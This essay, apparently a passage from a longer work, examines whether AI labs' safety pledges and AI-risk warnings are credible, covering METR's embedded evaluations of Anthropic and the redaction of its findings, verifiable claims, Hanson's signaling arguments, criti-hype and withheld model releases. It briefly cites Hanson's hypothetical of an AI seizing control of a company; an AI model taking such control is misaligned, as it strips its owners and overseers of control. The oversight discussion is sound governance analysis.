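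Anthropic's IPO may affect its future safety promises more than it reveals about its past ones. McQue (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* that critics expect public ownership to test the company's commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success. Anthropic now has a large new audience of investors who may punish it for keeping a costly promise.

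### When a promise binds

A simple example, with invented numbers, shows what would make a pledge worth believing. Suppose a careless lab would gain 10 by breaking a pledge, and that a breach would cost it 15 in lost staff, customers and goodwill if outsiders detected it. If they detect half of all breaches, the expected penalty is

0.5 × 15 = 7.5.

That is less than 10, so the lab will break the pledge when the time comes, and its promise is empty. If outsiders detect 80% of breaches, the expected penalty is

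0.8 × 15 = 12,

and the lab does better by keeping its word. In general, a pledge binds when *pL* > *G*, where *p* is the chance of detection, *L* is the loss from a detected breach and *G* is the gain from breaking the pledge. With these numbers, outsiders have to detect more than two thirds of breaches.

The gain from breaking a pledge can change after the lab makes it. If competition raises the gain from 10 to 13, a detection rate of 80% is no longer enough to deter a breach, even if the lab's character and the quality of inspections stay the same. This fits Anthropic's experience fairly well: it kept its policy while it could afford the safeguards and revised it when the next ones threatened to be ruinous. The loss can change too, because a company that can rewrite its pledge may never face the loss from a breach, only the probably smaller loss from a revision.

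Outside checking can therefore replace a costly signal, because people who can see a lab's test results, and what the lab did about them, have less need to infer its character from the revenue it gave up. Checking can also make a promise costly to break, as it does in the example when the detection rate rises from 50% to 80%. Careless labs then keep the promise too, as an aggressive government would in Patell and Guest's tied-hands case.

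### Claims that outsiders can check

Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and many coauthors set out this approach in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). They wanted developers to make *verifiable claims*, statements about an AI system or its developer that outsiders can check without trusting the speaker. A developer's statement that it trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing power could qualify if someone independent can measure that amount, but "We take safety seriously" does not.

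Brundage and his coauthors grouped the tools for checking claims into three kinds:

| Kind | Examples |
|---|---|
| Institutional | Outside audits, teams that try to make a system misbehave, rewards for finding flaws, shared records of incidents |
| Software | Logs that let an auditor reconstruct what happened, methods for interpreting models, techniques that protect private data |
| Hardware | Secure chips, precise measurement of computing power, more computing power for academic researchers |

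The tools support one another because an auditor can do little without reliable logs, and logs are of little use to the public unless someone independent is allowed to read them.

Brundage later argued that AI developers also need credible signals of benign intent. Intentions are harder to verify than computing power because no log records them. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether it delayed a model that failed them. Over several releases, that record would be better evidence of the company's intentions than its policy is.

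By 2026, outside evaluators were checking some of the companies' most important claims. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI doing AI research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was a survey of how people used the model, which had problems with its sample size and question framing. A company that lets an outside reviewer publish such criticism takes a risk that it would avoid by evaluating itself.

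For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR wrote each company a private report. The company then decided which nonpublic information METR could disclose, so METR could learn much more than it could publish.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot make all its safety evidence public because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it wants evaluators to study the evidence in private and publish reasoned conclusions.

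Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace. It cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

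METR's November report on Anthropic shows how much a right to redact can matter. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version was less definite, putting the central estimate just below 2x and saying the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97x. The difference matters because Anthropic's February policy had set its threshold for automated research at a doubling of the pace of progress.

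METR did its own assessment between August and October, using internal measurements and interviews with researchers. Most of the team judged that the models' progress on clearly defined tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

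Readers could not check most of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said the details were also commercially sensitive.

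A careful lab could sincerely give that reason, since a faster race is one of the dangers it worries about. A lab that only wanted to protect its lead or hide bad news could give the same reason, so outsiders can infer little about a lab's motive from it.

But METR had kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on what was missing. It could also publish its main conclusions freely. METR's access raises the chance that someone outside the company will notice a breach, but the company faces the penalty only if its audience believes METR without seeing the evidence. According to Brinsa, METR said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

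## Whether concern about AI risk is itself a signal

People who warn about AI may have reasons that have little to do with the danger. A warning can make the speaker look clever or public-spirited, and a company's warning can make its product sound powerful. Listeners therefore have to ask whether someone who didn't mean the warning would give it anyway, just as they do with safety promises.

### Hidden motives

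The economist Robin Hanson and the writer Kevin Simler argue in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018) that people often act for self-serving reasons, which they hide from others and themselves. Hanson explained the argument in a podcast interview, *Why we have to lie to ourselves* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Human groups enforce rules, and many rules depend on motive. For example, we excuse someone who hits us by accident but not someone who does it on purpose. People therefore benefit from having a respectable explanation ready for whatever they do. Hanson compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, who explains decisions without making them.

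For each area of life, Hanson and Simler take the usual explanation of why people do something, collect facts that don't fit it, and look for a motive that fits better. Patients are usually assumed to seek medical care to get well, for example, but when researchers asked patients facing a dangerous operation whether they would pay $50 to learn the death rates of local surgeons and hospitals, only 8% said yes. Hanson infers that medical care is partly a way for families to show that they care. He sees charity as partly a display of empathy, and politics as largely a display of loyalty. In Conversations with Tyler's *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception*, he describes conversation as "showing off your backpack of tools and skills." He doesn't think the respectable motive is always false. He compares it to the excuse that the dog ate the homework, which is believable only because it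 is sometimes true.

Voicing concern about AI risk can be a signal. Someone who worries aloud about superintelligent machines shows an ability to follow abstract arguments and a concern for humanity. The worry may also mark the speaker as a member of a group, such as the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and counts AI risk among its priorities. Ignoring the risk can also be a signal. Dismissing it looks sensible to people who consider it science fiction, and an AI company's employee who keeps quiet about it looks loyal.

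The theory can explain both concern and indifference, so it does not favor either side. To use it as Hanson and Simler do, a critic would need facts that are hard to explain if people are sincere. For instance, people who mainly wanted to look clever might avoid making predictions that others could check, or lose interest when the work became dull. Those who mainly wanted to avoid looking odd might dismiss the danger without reading any test results.

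### Hanson on AI fears

Hanson has written about AI risk for years, mostly about whether the danger is real. When he discusses people's motives, he usually cites something other than showing off. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he wrote that people "other" AIs, meaning they treat them as suspect outsiders. He attributed this partly to prejudice against "a metal mind" and partly to fear of change, made worse by ignorance of what future AIs will be like.

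His 2018 interview comes closer to a signaling explanation. He called effective altruism a "youth movement" whose members can rise faster by building something new than by climbing existing hierarchies. Asked whether ordinary self-interest could explain effective altruists' behavior, he said it might "go a long way" but did not claim to know how far. He also complained that people discussing AI risk move quickly to which futures they would prefer and spend little time on which are likely. He attributed this to people thinking about distant things in abstract terms. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, he wrote that AI risk had become "something of an industry."

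None of this is a claim that people worry about AI to impress others. Some critics of effective altruism do claim this, arguing that its members speculate about AI catastrophe to show how smart they are. It is a natural inference from *The Elephant in the Brain*, but Hanson does not draw it in his 2022 and 2023 essays on AI fears.

Robin Hanson's main argument is that most work on AI risk should wait. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he said that people will understand the problem better once they have concrete systems to study, and that money saved now will pay for more work later. He asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. He also worried that early alarms would lead the public to ignore later ones.

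Hanson's *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (June 2022) adds an argument about competition. If an AI scheduled a firm's taxis badly, the firm would notice and replace it. If an AI seized control of a company, the harm would fall mainly on the owners, as it does when human managers stop answering to them. Hanson would use liability insurance to cover damage to outsiders. He sees the fear that AI will take civilization somewhere we would not want to go as a fear of change in general, which would apply equally to genetic engineering or social media.

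Hanson accepts that waiting would be a mistake in one scenario, known as *foom*, where a single AI improves so suddenly that it overpowers everyone else before they can react. He thinks this is very unlikely because most innovation comes in many small steps. He was "honestly puzzled" that many experts reject the scenario and still consider AI risk urgent.

*The Elephant in the Brain* would explain this kind of puzzle by a hidden motive, but Hanson instead asked readers what he was missing. Two ordinary answers are that AI could become dangerous gradually if companies handed over more and more decisions to systems they did not understand, and that research on controlling those systems might take longer than building them.

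The case for waiting has also weakened since Hanson made it. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. By 2026 METR was measuring how much AI had sped up research inside Anthropic. Researchers can now study the kind of concrete systems Hanson wanted them to wait for.

### Criti-hype

Other skeptics focus more on how warnings help the industry than on how they raise the speaker's status. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined *criti-hype* in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong* to describe criticism that accepts, and so spreads, sellers' exaggerated claims about a technology's power. One of his targets was criticism of social media that took for granted the companies' supposed power to manipulate users.

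Extinction warnings could help AI companies in three ways. They could advertise the product, since a customer who hears that a model might help someone build a weapon may conclude that it can handle routine work such as processing invoices. They could also draw attention away from harms that AI is already doing. And they could lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

In *AI Risks*, Schneier and Sanders (2023) make the second and third of these charges. They contrast speculation about extinction with biased policing and hiring, and with the traumatic, poorly paid work that contractors in Kenya did for OpenAI. They borrow the historian David Brock's phrase "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have. They also argue that the rules favored by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta would be expensive to follow and would probably protect the leading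 companies from start-ups.

Schneier and Sanders write that the people who warn of extinction "are serious, and they mean the words they use." A warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement, so proof of sincerity does not answer the criti-hype charge. To answer it, we need to know whether the claims about AI's power are exaggerated and what effect the warnings have.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, to find out what would make them sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 campaign messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those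 about children. Existential risk came last overall, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This counts somewhat against the idea that extinction talk captures the public's attention. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the best-known extinction warnings and rose only in August 2025, after news stories about suicides linked to AI. But search data are a crude measure of attention, and lawmakers may respond to different things from the public.

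The test is less informative about advertising, because a message that fails to make someone sign a petition may still persuade an investor that AI will be enormously valuable. The method also only ranks messages against one another, so the weakest might still persuade some people. The survey did not measure whether speakers were sincere, but it suggests that someone who only wanted a popular cause would do better to talk about jobs.

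### Two models held back

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a text-writing model called GPT-2 but released only a small version, saying people might use the full version to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. News reports described the model as too dangerous to release. OpenAI published larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

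The delay in releasing GPT-2 fits both a careful lab that was unsure what people would do with a new technology and a lab that wanted attention. Attention was valuable to OpenAI that year, when it set up a for-profit arm in March and announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July. OpenAI gave up little revenue by waiting, because it was not selling GPT-2. The delay did annoy researchers who wanted to study the model, and some of them accused OpenAI of hype. It also offered limited protection, since two recent Brown University graduates released their own version in August, which they said would cost about $50,000 in computing to reproduce.

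Anthropic had more to lose when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release on April 7, 2026, because by then it had a large business selling access to its models. According to the University of Maryland, the limited release, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders prepare before less responsible groups had models with similar hacking abilities. A company that mainly wanted publicity could have given the same reason.

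A calculation with invented numbers shows how little the decision to withhold a model reveals by itself. Suppose a careful company would hold back such a model 90% of the time and a publicity-seeking one 60% of the time. An observer who started out thinking the two equally likely should now put the chance that the company is careful at

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

Now suppose the company also turns away large paying customers for months, although it has enough chips to serve them. If a careful company that had withheld the model would do this half the time and a publicity-seeking one only a tenth of the time, the chance rises to

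(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 88%.

The later conduct is more informative because a company that only wanted publicity would already have it and would now want sales. It would also help to know whether the company had stated in advance its conditions for a wider release, such as software makers fixing the flaws the model had found. If it had, outsiders could see whether the company timed the release to the repairs or to its sales plans. Independent tests of the model's hacking ability would show whether the company had exaggerated the danger, though not why it had held the model back.

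### What an insincere speaker would avoid

Someone who warned about AI to raise the value of an AI company would want to keep their equity in it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, risked losing his when he left in April 2024. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. Kevin Roose of the New York Times reported that the equity was worth about $1.7 million, and Kokotajlo said it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

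After Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said that it would not take back former employees' equity, so he did not lose his. But he expected to lose it when he refused to sign, so the refusal is just as informative about his priorities. It is hard to explain as marketing for OpenAI, and he probably would not have been willing to give up $1.7 million just to look clever. He might have hoped to gain standing among people who worry about AI, and he did later become a prominent forecaster, but he could not have counted on that. The agreements also make the silence of those who signed less informative, since OpenAI had given them a financial reason to keep quiet.

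Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company. His departure is weaker evidence than Kokotajlo's refusal because he was 75 and said his age was also a reason to leave. He also told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, which is hard for a scientist to say. But warning that an invention could overtake humanity also implies that it was a great invention. Schneier and Sanders describe Hinton and his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio as deeply invested in the idea that their creations have no limits.

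Signing an open letter usually involves giving up far less. In March 2023, Elon Musk signed a letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. He had incorporated xAI, a new competitor, earlier that month. A pause would have helped a company that had not trained anything yet, so his signature is weak evidence that he feared the technology. Signing is riskier for an employee whose boss disagrees with the letter.

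In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to find ways to pace automated AI research. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, with support from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would shape the rules for its own benefit.

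Sacks's charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Assessments and outside tests cost a small company more, relative to its revenue, than a large one. A waiting period and a government veto over training would first affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. A company interested only in shutting out rivals would ask for the assessments and tests but not the waiting period or the veto.

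But a company gives up little by asking for a strict law that may never pass. Companies that keep racing in the meantime aren't necessarily hypocritical, since a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down while refusing to do so alone. Unwillingness to slow down alone was one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pledge to pause. Companies reveal more by how they act when a law is close to passing. Schneier and Sanders report that during negotiations over the European Union's AI rules, large American companies pleaded for their general-purpose AI to be exempted from the strictest requirements. If Anthropic lobbied for the waiting period even when Congress was about to impose it, that would be much better evidence of sincerity than an essay.

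### Motive and truth

Even a correct account of why people worry about AI does not settle whether they are right to worry. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith shows this by reconstructing Hanson's argument. Worried people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill people, seize power or pursue worthless goals. Hanson thinks these expectations are false, and concludes that the extra fear is mere partiality toward one's own group. His conclusion depends on the expectations being false, because if AIs really are more dangerous than future humans, there is no prejudice to explain.

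*The Psychology of AI Doom*, an essay published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, discusses several motives for what it calls fear mongering. But it concedes that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and that arguments over a policy should usually stick to its effects.

Sacrifices have a similar limit. Kokotajlo's refusal is good evidence that he believed what he said about OpenAI, but he could have been just as willing to lose the money if he was wrong about where AI was heading. Wiblin and Harris begin their interview by describing the doctors who treated King Charles II of England in 1685. The doctors made him swallow a toxic metal and prodded him with a red-hot poker, and he died. Hanson suspects that the doctors wanted everyone to see that they had done all they could. Whatever their motive, it did not affect whether the treatments worked.
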